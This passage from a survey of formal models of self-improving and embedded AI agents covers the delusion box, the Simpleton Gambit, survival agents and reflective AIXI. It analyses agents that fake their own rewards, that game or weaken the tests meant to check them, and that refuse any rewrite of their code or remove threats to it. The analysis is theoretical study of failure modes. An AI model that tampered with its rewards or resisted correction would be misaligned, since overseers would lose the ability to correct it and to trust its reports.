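Within the repaired framework, the best self-modifying agent does exactly as well as the best fixed policy, because every self-modifying policy has an ordinary counterpart of equal value. An agent that already plans perfectly therefore gains nothing by rewriting itself. Program A, which waited two cycles before installing "output 1", gained from its rewrite only because it had started badly. A perfect planner that knew the rules would have chosen 1 from the beginning.

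The result also limits how much a nearly perfect agent can gain by modifying itself. If its expected utility is within 0.01 of the best possible, no rewrite can add more than 0.01. In Good's argument, greater intelligence causes further improvement, but in this framework an agent has less room to improve its decisions as they approach the ideal.

This is a weaker objection to the self-improvement premise than it may appear, because all real machines are far from perfect planners. Even a perfect planner might build other machines, as the agent with the lever did, because they could help it act even if it could not think any better. The result does show that an agent can gain by rewriting itself to make better decisions only if it makes mistakes or lacks the computing power to find the best action. A framework that places no limit on computation removes the second reason.

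In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) comes to much the same view of his own proposition. He restates it for agents with unlimited resources that stand outside their environment, then argues that this framework cannot adequately evaluate self-improvement. An agent with limited resources can only approximate the value of its options, and more computing power would improve the approximations. To work out by how much, the agent would have to calculate what it would decide with the extra power, but it lacks the resources to do so, and in real time the environment would keep changing while it tried.

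He proposes solving this by having the agent learn a model of itself from its record. The agent calculates how much value followed each of its past actions, and learns to predict how much would follow the actions it might take next. It could then estimate roughly what an upgrade is worth from experience, without first simulating the upgraded version.

Hibbard also reports an experiment in which computing power decides the outcome. Two programs play matching pennies, a game in which each shows heads or tails and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Each program uses a table to learn its opponent's habits. The tables start at equal length, but a program's table grows when it wins and shrinks when it loses. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually takes all the resources and the other can never recover. A longer table is valuable to programs like these, but a program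 can defend itself with little computation by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability, which wins half its games on average against any opponent.

### Small errors that grow

Agents that have something to gain from a rewrite can also get the rewrite wrong. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak take the realistic agent of the 2016 theorem and make it slightly imperfect. An "ε-optimizer" chooses actions whose expected utility is at most ε below the best available. They prove that after self-modifying for t cycles, such an agent may on average fall short of its original policy by as much as

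min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

where the second term is the most utility that anyone could get. The first term grows exponentially with t.

In a simple case from their proof, an agent gets 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0 in every cycle. With γ = 0.9, the most it can get is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Let the permitted error ε be 0.1. The agent plays 1 for 44 cycles, installing a new policy each time, and the policy for cycle 45 plays 0 from then on, as do all its successors. The loss measured from cycle 1 is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted error, although the loss measured from cycle 45 is the full 10. Heavier discounting lets total failure begin sooner, in cycle 6 with γ = 0.5 and the same ε.

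A fixed program could play the same sequence of moves as a self-modifying agent. Tětek and colleagues instead compare the self-modifying agent with one that keeps its decision procedure and so stays within ε of the best in every situation. Self-modification removes that guarantee, because only the first version has to be nearly optimal, and that version heavily discounts distant failures.

This decline would barely lower the agent's Υ. If the rewards in the example are divided by 10 to keep the total within 1, the game can be one of Legg and Hutter's environments, and the agent loses less than 1 per cent of the available reward. A snapshot of the agent taken at cycle 45 would score zero in the same game. The snapshot's score is a much better guide for a process that is supposed to continue over many generations.

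Other kinds of imperfection are less dangerous. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that optimize perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the environment, or too much impatience. The losses from these errors do not grow, however long the agent runs. If an agent's utility function is off by at most 0.01 in each cycle and γ is 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10. The agent still plans perfectly by its own standards, so the earlier theorem applies and it keeps those standards.

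All these figures describe the worst case, and many ε-optimizers would do much better. The model has no human operators who might notice the decline and correct it. It also keeps the dualistic setting and treats self-modification as a special kind of action, because Tětek and colleagues doubt that one can define self-modification without a clear boundary between agent and environment. Setting ε to zero recovers the 2016 result.

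### Learners that outgrow their evidence

Current systems usually judge a change to themselves by testing it on limited data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study when a learner can change itself this way without losing its ability to learn. They use a standard guarantee from learning theory called PAC learnability. A family of rules is PAC learnable if, for any chosen margin of error, some number of examples is enough, whatever their source, for a learner to probably find a rule within that margin of the best in the family.

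Their example is a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once, so it can label two points in any way but cannot produce plus, minus, plus on three. A polynomial of degree 2 can. In general, polynomials of degree d can fit every labelling of up to d + 1 points, and this maximum is the family's capacity, or VC dimension. If the learner can raise its own degree whenever this seems useful, each increase lets it fit the available examples at least as well as before. By degree 19 it can fit any labels for 20 points, even labels chosen by coin toss, so a good fit no longer indicates that it has learned anything.

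Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the capacity of everything the learner could reach, taken together, stays below some fixed limit. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because a family with a single rule has a capacity of zero, but a union of many such families can have any capacity. A change may therefore look like an improvement given the current evidence and still undermine the conditions for learning from later evidence, a conflict they call the "utility–learning tension". Changes that only affect how the learner searches a fixed family, such as switching to another training algorithm, do not cause this problem.

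As a remedy, Wang and colleagues apply two tests to every proposed change. The new version must beat the old one on separate validation data by a set margin, and it must stay within a family of limited capacity that was fixed beforehand. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount τ, which also limits the number of changes. If τ is 2 percentage points, a learner that starts with an error of 30 per cent, in a family whose best rule has an error of 10 per cent, can make at most ten changes. The learner must not be able to weaken the tests, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem.

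The theorem is about guarantees, and a learner without one may still learn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts. They also assume that examples arrive independently from a fixed source, which is rarely true of an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to human oversight, which also gives a system a finite amount of feedback. An agent that has changed itself too freely might satisfy every correction it receives without generalizing from any of them.

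*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for programs in general, no automatic test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Suppose the current program outputs 0 where 1 would be better. The proposed replacement runs the test on itself, then outputs 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it. The test therefore either accepts a replacement that is no better or rejects one that is. This result doesn't rule out the tests that Wang and colleagues propose, because those tests reject real improvements that are too small or that need too much capacity.

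A perfect test becomes possible if "better" means a higher score within a fixed time limit, on a finite list of proposals. Moser and colleagues show that a series of changes can each raise this limited score while lowering the true one. For instance, each change might make the program win one more of the ten games in a test but lose five more games outside it. After ten changes, the program would win every game in the test but fewer games overall.

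Restricting the available changes can also limit improvement. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that a self-modifying coding agent's gains diminish if quality has an upper limit and the set of changes the agent can reach stays fixed. The agent may delay this by rewriting its scaffold, the software that connects a language model to its tools. For example, an agent stuck on an unreliable test might write itself a small debugging program and find repairs that it could not have reached before. Unbounded improvement would also require changes to the model's weights or architecture, and an evaluation that develops along with them. Wang and colleagues' guarantee depends on a limit to what the learner can reach, so it would eventually stop applying to a process that kept extending its reach without limit. A fixed limit could still be high enough to allow a great deal of improvement.

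## Measures for agents that the environment can rewrite and run

In all these models of self-modification, only the agent can change its code. The computer scientists Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed that protection in stages. In 2011 they studied how different agents would behave if the agents could control their own inputs and if the environment had access to their programs. In 2012 they moved the agent's memory, and then its computation, into the environment. They also proposed a measure of intelligence that drops most of the assumptions behind Υ.

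### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. In each cycle the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box. The program may change the next observation before it reaches the agent. At first the box passes observations on unchanged. The box stands for any shortcut to high utility that the designers did not intend, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives out rewards.

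Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan in the same way as AIXI but want different things. The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle. It will do this once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and let r be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per cycle. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), because no reward exceeds 1 even in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box by the time

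P > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.5, any probability above two-thirds is enough.

The goal-seeking agent tries to make its observations match a pattern, and each cycle of delay halves the value of success. If the agent needs ten cycles to reach the goal by ordinary actions, but the box can display a matching pattern in three, then using the box is worth at least P/2³ and ordinary actions are worth 1/2¹⁰. The agent therefore uses the box once P is above 1/128.

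The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 whenever it predicts the next observation correctly. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the environments it still considers possible, counted by weight. The agent therefore makes about 100 errors before it learns an environment with a weight of 2^(−100). If all the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of 2^(−10), about ten errors are enough to convince the agent that it is in one of them. It then programs the box to show something predictable, such as endless zeros, and never learns what lies behind the box.

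Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers intended. It prefers histories that it considered improbable, because these rule out the most environments, and a box that it programmed itself cannot surprise it. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that it will not use the box consistently. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explains that an agent can fake its rewards but cannot give itself new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put in the box. The 2011 agent could mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. Orseau says that a later version, developed with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, does not have this defect.

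The box also harms the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker more than the reward-seeker. They have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world, while the reward-seeker only has to replace one number and can still see it.

Hibbard points out that these arguments are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau state them formally. He also thinks the knowledge-seeker's utility function is too specialized to be a general answer, since people will want agents with many other goals.

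A new measure of intelligence is needed when the environment has access to the agent's code. A delusion box alone does not require one, because the box and the world behind it can together form one of Legg and Hutter's environments. Using the box there raises Υ, just as tampering with a rewarded scoreboard does.

### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, let the environment read the agent's program but not write to it. Read access is enough for the environment to make the agent an offer they call the Simpleton Gambit. The entry *Simpleton Gambit* on the online forum LessWrong describes it as the chance of a higher reward than the agent could get any other way, on condition that the agent rewrites itself so that it can only ever take some default action. An agent that maximizes utility accepts the offer.

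No environment in Υ's sum can make reward depend on whether an agent has given up its intelligence. It could reward an agent for acting like a simpleton by choosing 0 in every cycle, but an intelligent agent could do this and still be able to choose 1 later. An environment that reads the agent's code can check whether it has given up that ability.

The offer must be something the agent wants. A goal-seeker has reason to accept if the environment will bring about its goal sooner than the agent could. A prediction-seeker may accept if its observations will become perfectly predictable, though one that already predicts nearly everything has little to gain. Even a knowledge-seeker can be persuaded, because the environment, unlike the delusion box, can supply information the agent doesn't have. This could be a long series of surprises that the agent could not find for itself.

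Suppose that an agent normally receives a reward of 0.6 per cycle, that a genuine offer to become a simpleton would raise this to 1, and that accepting a false offer would reduce it to 0. The agent should accept only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the offer is genuine. If it is that sure, then the better it plans, the more reliably it will make itself stupid. Good's argument assumes that intelligent machines will use their intelligence to produce more of it, but here an intelligent machine has a good reason to reduce its own.

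### Agents that can lose their code

Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's program as well, though an infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs that program. In each cycle the agent outputs an ordinary action, a program for the delusion box and a proposal for its own next program. The environment returns an observation and the program that will actually run. The agent is now mortal in the sense that the environment can replace it with a program that no longer pursues its goal.

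This suggests a fifth agent, the survival agent, which earns 1 in every cycle in which its code is exactly what it was at the start. Exploring helps this agent learn about dangers, but the agent may also have to stop exploring. If it comes to believe that an action will delete its program for one cycle, it never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless.

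Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeker with a delusion box can turn into a survival agent. They consider a special case in which the agent's code can only be the original program or a simpleton that sets the box to show a reward of 0. The original program, if it acts optimally, sets the box to show 1. The agent's reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact. This is also the survival agent's utility, so both have the same best policy. The reward-seeker no longer needs the outside world for its rewards, but it has to keep watching for anything there that threatens its program.

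With only two programs to choose from, no improvement is possible. A true survival agent would have to refuse every upgrade, even one that made it better at surviving, because any change to its code counts as death. A reward-seeker with more choices could accept an upgrade as long as the new program kept the box at 1. It would then have a motive for self-improvement, but only to protect itself and its box.

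The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker face a conflict because they need to see to stay safe, and the box blinds them. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The prediction-seeker would have to accept prediction errors to live longer. The knowledge-seeker also needs to protect its code, but survival isn't enough for it, because it would learn nothing in a dull world. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best design for a general AI. They mean only that it does what its utility function was written to make it do, not that people would want such a machine.

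### A budget of time and memory

In their 2012 paper, Orseau and Ring move from how such agents behave to how one might score them. They build their measure in steps, first combining Υ with Stuart Russell's scheme for programs that have to act by a deadline. A machine built like AIXI would compute forever without taking its first action. Russell's weaker standard, "bounded optimality", requires only that a program do at least as well, on average over a set of environments, as any other program that could run on the same machine.

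In the combined version, a program may use at most t̃ steps of computation per cycle and l̃ bits of memory. The memory holds both its code and its working data. In cycle t, the current program πₜ sees only the latest observation o, and outputs an action a together with the program πₜ₊₁ that will run in the next cycle. If it runs out of time or space, the system uses default values. With h for the history so far, the value of πₜ is

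V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(a, πₜ₊₁ | o) Σ ρ(o′ | h a) [γₜ u(h a o′) + V(πₜ₊₁, h a o′)].

The outer sum runs over everything the program might output, and the inner sum over each observation o′ that might follow. The probabilities of these observations come from ρ, a weighted mixture of possible environments like the one in Υ. The utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of cycle t. These weights add up to 1. The square brackets contain the utility from this cycle plus the value of everything the next program will do.

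A program here receives no record of the past except what its predecessor wrote into it. For example, the player who counts heads in the coin game has to produce a copy of its program with updated totals after each round. Learning is therefore the same operation as rewriting one's code, and a tester no longer has to decide which parts of a system are code and which are memory.

The limits also mean that an efficient program can now have a higher value than a wasteful one, such as the giant look-up table, if the wasteful one exceeds them. To play 1,000 rounds, the counting player needs a few lines of code and about 20 bits for its two totals. A machine with a billion bits of memory cannot hold the table for even 20 rounds.

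Nobody can calculate these values, because ρ covers too many environments, but a computer could run the program with the highest value. That program still has the protection that every agent has under Υ. The environment responds only to the program's actions, and only the program chooses the next program.

### Proposing a successor to the environment

Orseau and Ring remove this protection by defining a space-embedded agent, whose code and memory are stored in the environment. In each cycle, the program πₜ outputs an action and a candidate for the next program, π′ₜ₊₁. The environment then returns an observation and the actual next program, πₜ₊₁, which may be the candidate, an edited version of it, or something unrelated. The value has the same form as before, except that the environment determines the probability of πₜ₊₁.

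This solves the problem of the technician who replaced program C in the prize game. C proposes itself as its successor in every cycle. After cycle 2 the environment returns "output 1" instead, and the new program wins the remaining 0.25. The new program's decisions now count as the agent's, whereas under Υ they counted as part of the environment.

The framework can also represent the engineer who deletes any instruction to wait. A single environment can start with an idle cycle to give the engineer time, then change program B into "output 1" and leave C unchanged, so that B earns 1 and C earns nothing. No environment in Legg and Hutter's set could do this.

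Observations are no longer strictly necessary, because an environment that can write to the agent's program can put any information there directly. It can also insert false information or erase what is there. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, study environments that alter an agent's memory, and find that even infinite computing power gives little assurance that a memory is genuine. In some of these environments, an agent must act at random to do as well as possible. For example, suppose an environment wipes the agent's memory after every guess and rewards any guess that differs from the one before. An agent that follows a fixed rule is in the same state every time, so it repeats its guess and is never rewarded, while an agent that tosses a coin is rewarded half the time. AIXI never needs to act at random, because in the dualistic framework some fixed rule is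 always among the best policies.

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, relaxes the separation less drastically. It lets the environment simulate the agent and respond to what the agent would have done in other situations. For instance, an environment might reward an action only if the agent would have taken the same action after losing the previous round. To do well, an agent generally has to consider its own hypothetical behavior, so the scores can measure self-reflection. This approach keeps Υ's method of testing one agent in many environments. But the environments run the agent without changing it, so they cannot represent a rewrite from outside or the agent's death.

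### An enemy for every agent

An environment that can read an agent's code can reward that agent differently from all others. Orseau and Ring use this to show that no embedded reward-seeking agent is, in the long run, as good as every other agent in all environments. For any agent π, there is an environment that checks which program it contains and, in every cycle, gives the minimum reward of 0 if the program is π and the maximum reward of 1 otherwise. Every other agent therefore does better than π in this environment.

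The conclusion itself is less surprising than it looks, because it also holds for agents outside their environments. In one possible world, a first action of 0 leads to a reward of 1 forever and a first action of 1 leads to no reward. In its mirror image, the effects are swapped. An agent that starts with 0 fails in the mirror image, one that starts with 1 fails in the original, and one that tosses a coin falls short of the best on average in both. Embedding adds a more thorough kind of failure. The agent in the mirror image could have succeeded by acting differently, but π's enemy ignores its actions and responds only to its code.

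The result also allows for an agent that is best on average, which is how Orseau and Ring define the best agent. If ρ gives simple environments more weight, an environment that punishes one particular program gets little weight, because its description has to identify that program. If describing the program takes at least a million bits, the weight would be at most about 2^(−1,000,000). But an environment that punishes a broad class of programs can be much easier to describe. One that punishes every program longer than 1,000 bits is simple, and it would lower the value of nearly every highly capable program.

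### When the environment does the computing

The space-embedded agent still has a computer outside the world, which runs its program instantly and for free. Orseau and Ring now move this computer inside. What the program does and what the rest of the world does in response are both computations by the environment, so they merge into a single step, in which the environment takes the agent's past and produces its next state. The value of a "space-time-embedded" agent is

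V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

Here πₜ is everything in the agent's part of the world at time t, both code and data, and π₁…πₜ₋₁ is the sequence of its earlier states. The sum is over every possible next state, and ρ gives the probability that the environment produces each one. The utility u and the weights γₜ have the same roles as before, except that u now assigns values to sequences of states. Actions and observations have no separate symbols because both are changes in the state of the world.

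The score of a starting program π₁ is V(π₁), and the best agent is the highest-scoring program of at most l̃ bits. Without this limit, the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret l̃ as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. The limit applies only at the start, so the agent may grow afterwards if the environment has room. No time limit is necessary, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. An agent may be able to improve the physical computer it runs on.

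Their main example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbors are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. These rules produce "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid and can destroy what they hit. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart". The utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards, so the best agent is the starting square whose heart survives longest in expectation. To protect its heart from gliders, the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways.

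Suppose that an unprotected heart has a 20 per cent chance of being hit at each step. A second square surrounds the heart with a shield that cuts the risk to 5 per cent. A third has no shield, but if it survives the first step, it has learned to dodge every later glider. If all steps up to some horizon count equally, the expected number of steps that each heart survives is:

| Starting square | Horizon of 5 steps | Horizon of 1,000 steps |
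|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 2.7 | 4 |
| Shielded | 4.3 | 19 |
| Learner | 4.0 | 800 |

Dividing by the horizon length gives V. The shield scores higher over 5 steps and the learner scores much higher over 1,000, so whether the measure favors learning depends on γ.

*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) similarly treats the agent as a computation that a sufficiently powerful environment carries out through its own changes of state. It also uses that environment as the reference machine for measuring complexity. Υ leaves the choice of reference machine open, and the environment is a natural choice because the shortest program for something is then the shortest one that the agent's own world could run.

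### One value for the whole lineage

The space-time-embedded measure can represent nearly everything the self-improvement premise describes. A program can rewrite itself, design better hardware, build successors or destroy itself by accident, and V weights each possibility by its probability. Orseau and Ring say the equation precisely represents the goal of people trying to build general AI. Those people have to choose which program to start, and V ranks the candidates by everything that would follow from starting each one.

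But the premise compares one generation with the next, so Chalmers's condition needs a separate value for each system in the series, and V(π₁) is a single number for them all. Suppose the learner in the Game of Life improves for 1,000 steps and becomes far more capable. The 0.8 it scored at the start already includes all this improvement. The same problem arises for a self-rewriting program in Υ, whose original score included every later change.

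The equation does supply later values, since V(π₁…πₜ) is the expected utility from time t onwards. These values reflect the agent's situation as well as its ability. A heart that has drifted into an empty corner of the grid has a high value, even if the pattern around it is no more capable than before. A much more capable pattern in the path of a hundred gliders may have a lower value. The later values also shrink over time, as the reward still to come did in the prize game. Rescaling them would not remove the effect of luck.

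A tester could try to remove the luck by copying the agent's state at time t, as with Υ, and using it as the starting program in a fresh world. This works for a self-contained program, but an embedded agent may have put part of its intelligence into its surroundings. For example, a pattern might build a wall outside its own square and then dismantle its machinery for dodging, which it no longer needs. Behind the wall, its risk is 1 per cent per step and its heart survives for about 99 of the next 1,000 steps. A copy of the square alone, in a fresh world with the original risk of 20 per cent, would survive for about 4. Copying the wall as well would be fairer, but the tester might then also have to copy the empty space that the wall encloses, and so on outwards. People present much the same problem, since an engineer without tools, books or colleagues could not design a computer.

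The equation does not specify where the agent ends. Orseau and Ring suggest that because the boundary may blur once the agent starts interacting with its world, πₜ may later be no more than a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function examines, possibly all of it. Their framework lets people ask where the agent ends but does not answer the question, and scoring successive machines requires an answer at every step.

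### What still comes from outside

The agent is now fully inside its world, but its utility function u is not. Orseau and Ring note that u and γ belong to the definition of V and need not appear in the agent. No agent can tamper with u, because it is a mathematical function that the tester applies to the record. A measure with a single u is also much narrower than Υ, which tests an agent on a huge variety of goals because different environments reward different things.

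In the heart example, an agent can get the highest possible value without doing anything. A square of four live cells in the Game of Life never changes if nothing hits it, because each cell has exactly three live neighbors. If this square is the heart and the rest of the grid is empty, its utility is 1 at every step. The square would do badly in a world full of gliders, so the measure favors intelligence only to the extent that u and ρ make intelligence useful. Averaging over many utility functions could restore some breadth, but someone would have to choose a weight for each function, much as Legg and Hutter had to for environments.

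The world model ρ is harder to supply. It has to give the probability of each possible next state of the agent given all its earlier states, so it must account for physics, other agents and the agent's own thinking. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal mixture adjusted for what people know about the real world, but admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ".

Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, proposes one way to define ρ without a separate description of the world. He gives each sequence of states a probability based on the length of the programs that would output it, with shorter programs counting for more, and then updates these probabilities on the agent's present state. However, he applies the equation to human minds, with the utility of a state equal to the pleasure in it minus the suffering. V then measures how well things are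 likely to go for a mind. A contented person with good prospects could have a higher value than a more intelligent person in worse circumstances, which is reasonable for a measure of welfare but not of intelligence.

Wyeth and Hutter have a more general doubt about Orseau and Ring's final model. They accept that it seems to capture all the problems of being part of one's environment, but they are not convinced that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. The dualistic framework assumes much more, and those assumptions make it possible to prove, for example, that the best policy learns in a particular way.

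Orseau had already answered similar complaints in the MIRI interview. When people objected that the framework was too general, he agreed that it can describe even a stone, which ignores its inputs and always outputs the same value, but replied that reality is equally general. For example, an AI that can copy itself and spread its parts over many computers and robots may not be identifiable as a single entity with inputs and outputs. When people objected that the framework was too difficult, he said, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". He and Ring had wanted a framework closer to reality rather than one with easy theorems. He thinks the traditional picture is quite safe as long as the agent's "skull" never breaks or ages and nothing outside it, such as heat or a magnetic field, can affect the brain inside. He doesn't expect these conditions to hold for future AI systems, which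 will probably face a huge number of attempts to modify them.

This is a good reason to want embedded models, especially for machines that are supposed to redesign themselves. It is a weaker reply to Wyeth and Hutter, who complain that the theory implies too little. If a stone and a mind both receive a value in the same way, any distinction between them must come from u and ρ, which the framework leaves open. Orseau and Ring concede that their framework may be a step backwards for narrow AI, because it hides the exchange of actions and observations and makes an agent's behavior harder to analyze.

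The framework also does not address a problem that any machine faces when it designs a successor. An embedded agent that predicts the results of its actions must also predict its own calculations, because they are events in the same world. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by defining the best agent from outside, as the starting program with the highest value. That program will reason about itself as much as is useful in its environment, but the definition does not show how it could.

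## Whether an ideal agent can reason about itself and its successors

AIXI is a natural place to look for such reasoning because Hutter fully specified how it predicts. It uses a weighted list of environments and is guaranteed to learn to predict its world only if that world is on the list. The list does not include worlds that contain a second AIXI.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own list

AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The program's estimates never fall and they approach the true probability, but nobody can tell in general how close they are at any stage.

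AIXI's own behavior does not meet this condition. AIXI chooses between two actions by comparing their expected rewards, each of which is a sum over infinitely many environments. A program imitating AIXI might estimate after a year that one action leads by 0.41 to 0.40, but later estimates could reverse the order. If the two values are exactly equal, the order might keep reversing forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that AIXI is not even "limit-computable", which would require only that some program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit-computable, but no program can approximate it from below, so it is also missing from the list.

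This does not stop AIXI from learning to predict ordinary programs, however clever they are. If AIXI gives the true environment some positive weight w, a condition called a "grain of truth", its predictions converge to the true probabilities. It then loses at most log₂(1/w) bits of accuracy in total compared with a predictor that knew the environment from the start. A weight of 2^(−20) limits the loss to 20 bits, but a weight of zero gives no limit. AIXI gives zero weight to an environment that contains another AIXI agent, so when two AIXI agents play matching pennies, neither is guaranteed ever to learn to predict the other.

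Adding the missing agent to the list doesn't help. Suppose two players each have a list of strategies that the other might be using. If player 2 adds player 1's actual strategy to its list, its beliefs change, and its own best strategy may change too. The new strategy may not be on player 1's list. If player 1 adds it, player 1's best strategy may change, and so on.

A few short lists avoid this. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* describes one by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Every strategy on the list cooperates until some fixed round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using,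 the best reply is also on the list. For instance, a player who is almost sure the opponent will start defecting in round 10 should start in round 9. It is much harder to find a list with this property that also contains every computable strategy.

### One set of rules for actions and observations

Joint AIXI is the most direct attempt to include AIXI in its own model of the world. It uses a single set of rules to predict both its actions and its observations. According to Wyeth and Hutter, researchers had usually assumed that this approach would fail, but nobody had proved it.

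Joint AIXI's behavior is still missing from its own list, because it too picks the best action by a comparison that no program can approximate from below. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat its actions as if an adversary had chosen them, and ask how badly its predictions could go wrong. In their simple test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives that digit as its reward.

Ordinary AIXI learns this environment whatever actions it takes. If the copying rule has a weight of 1/1,000, the probability that AIXI assigns to an unbroken series of copies never falls below 1/1,000. That probability is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the next copy in each round, so these must approach 1. For joint AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter show that some sequence of actions makes the corresponding product fall to zero. This could happen, for example, if the agent kept returning to a probability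 of 0.9 for the next copy. After 66 such rounds, the product would be below 1/1,000.

This happens because a hypothesis in joint AIXI can gain weight by predicting actions, whereas in AIXI it gains weight only by predicting observations and rewards. A rule that is wrong about the rewards can therefore overtake the copying rule by predicting the agent's actions better.

Normalizing Joint AIXI's probabilities removes the problem in many cases. Like AIXI's, these probabilities can sum to less than 1. Normalization scales them up until they sum to 1, so 0.3 for one digit and 0.5 for the other become 0.375 and 0.625. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized predictions approach certainty in every deterministic environment, even against an adversary's actions. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

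The counterexample shows only that a guarantee is missing, and the agent might still behave well in any reasonable environment. No program can generate the adversary's sequence of actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose it. They also describe a third way of predicting, which keeps the joint rules but judges each one only by how well it predicts observations and rewards. This method learns to predict the copying environment just as AIXI does.

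### An oracle for its own users

Other researchers made the list longer. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether any given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle cannot answer the same questions about machines that use it. Those questions require a stronger oracle, and questions about machines that use the stronger oracle require one stronger still. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the "reflective oracle", which answers questions about machines that use it.

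Each question names a machine, its input and a number p, and asks whether the machine will output 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. This exception prevents a contradiction. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always says "yes", the machine always outputs 0, and if it always says "no", the machine always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, and a random answer is then allowed.

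The exception has very little effect, because a machine can still locate any probability to within a thousandth in ten questions by asking about 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. If a machine might run forever without an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, but the definition does not specify how.

Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose list contains every environment that a machine with a reflective oracle can generate. Such a machine can also follow the best policy for this list, so the agent has a grain of truth even in a world with other equally powerful agents, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein extended the idea to games in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) and proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable.

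*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* argues that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplies a solution. If the players know the rules of a repeated game and each chooses the best reply to its beliefs, they eventually play almost as they would in an equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategy. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. If the players don't know the rules, choosing the best reply may not be enough, because they may never explore. The guarantee for unknown games covers players who occasionally pick an environment from their list at random, according to its weight, and act for a while as if it were real.

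Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program could approximate the agent better and better the longer it ran. No one has shown this for AIXI itself. They see one serious limitation, which is that the agent has unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement. Like any ideal planner, it can predict what a successor would do, but it gains nothing by rewriting itself or by having a successor that thinks better than it does.

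### Learning to predict oneself

Reflective AIXI can have beliefs about other agents like itself, but not about which policy it is following. Self-AIXI has beliefs about its own policy because its self-model is a weighted list of policies that might be its own. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI as an agent that picks the action with the highest expected reward at each step, assuming it will afterwards behave as this self-model predicts.

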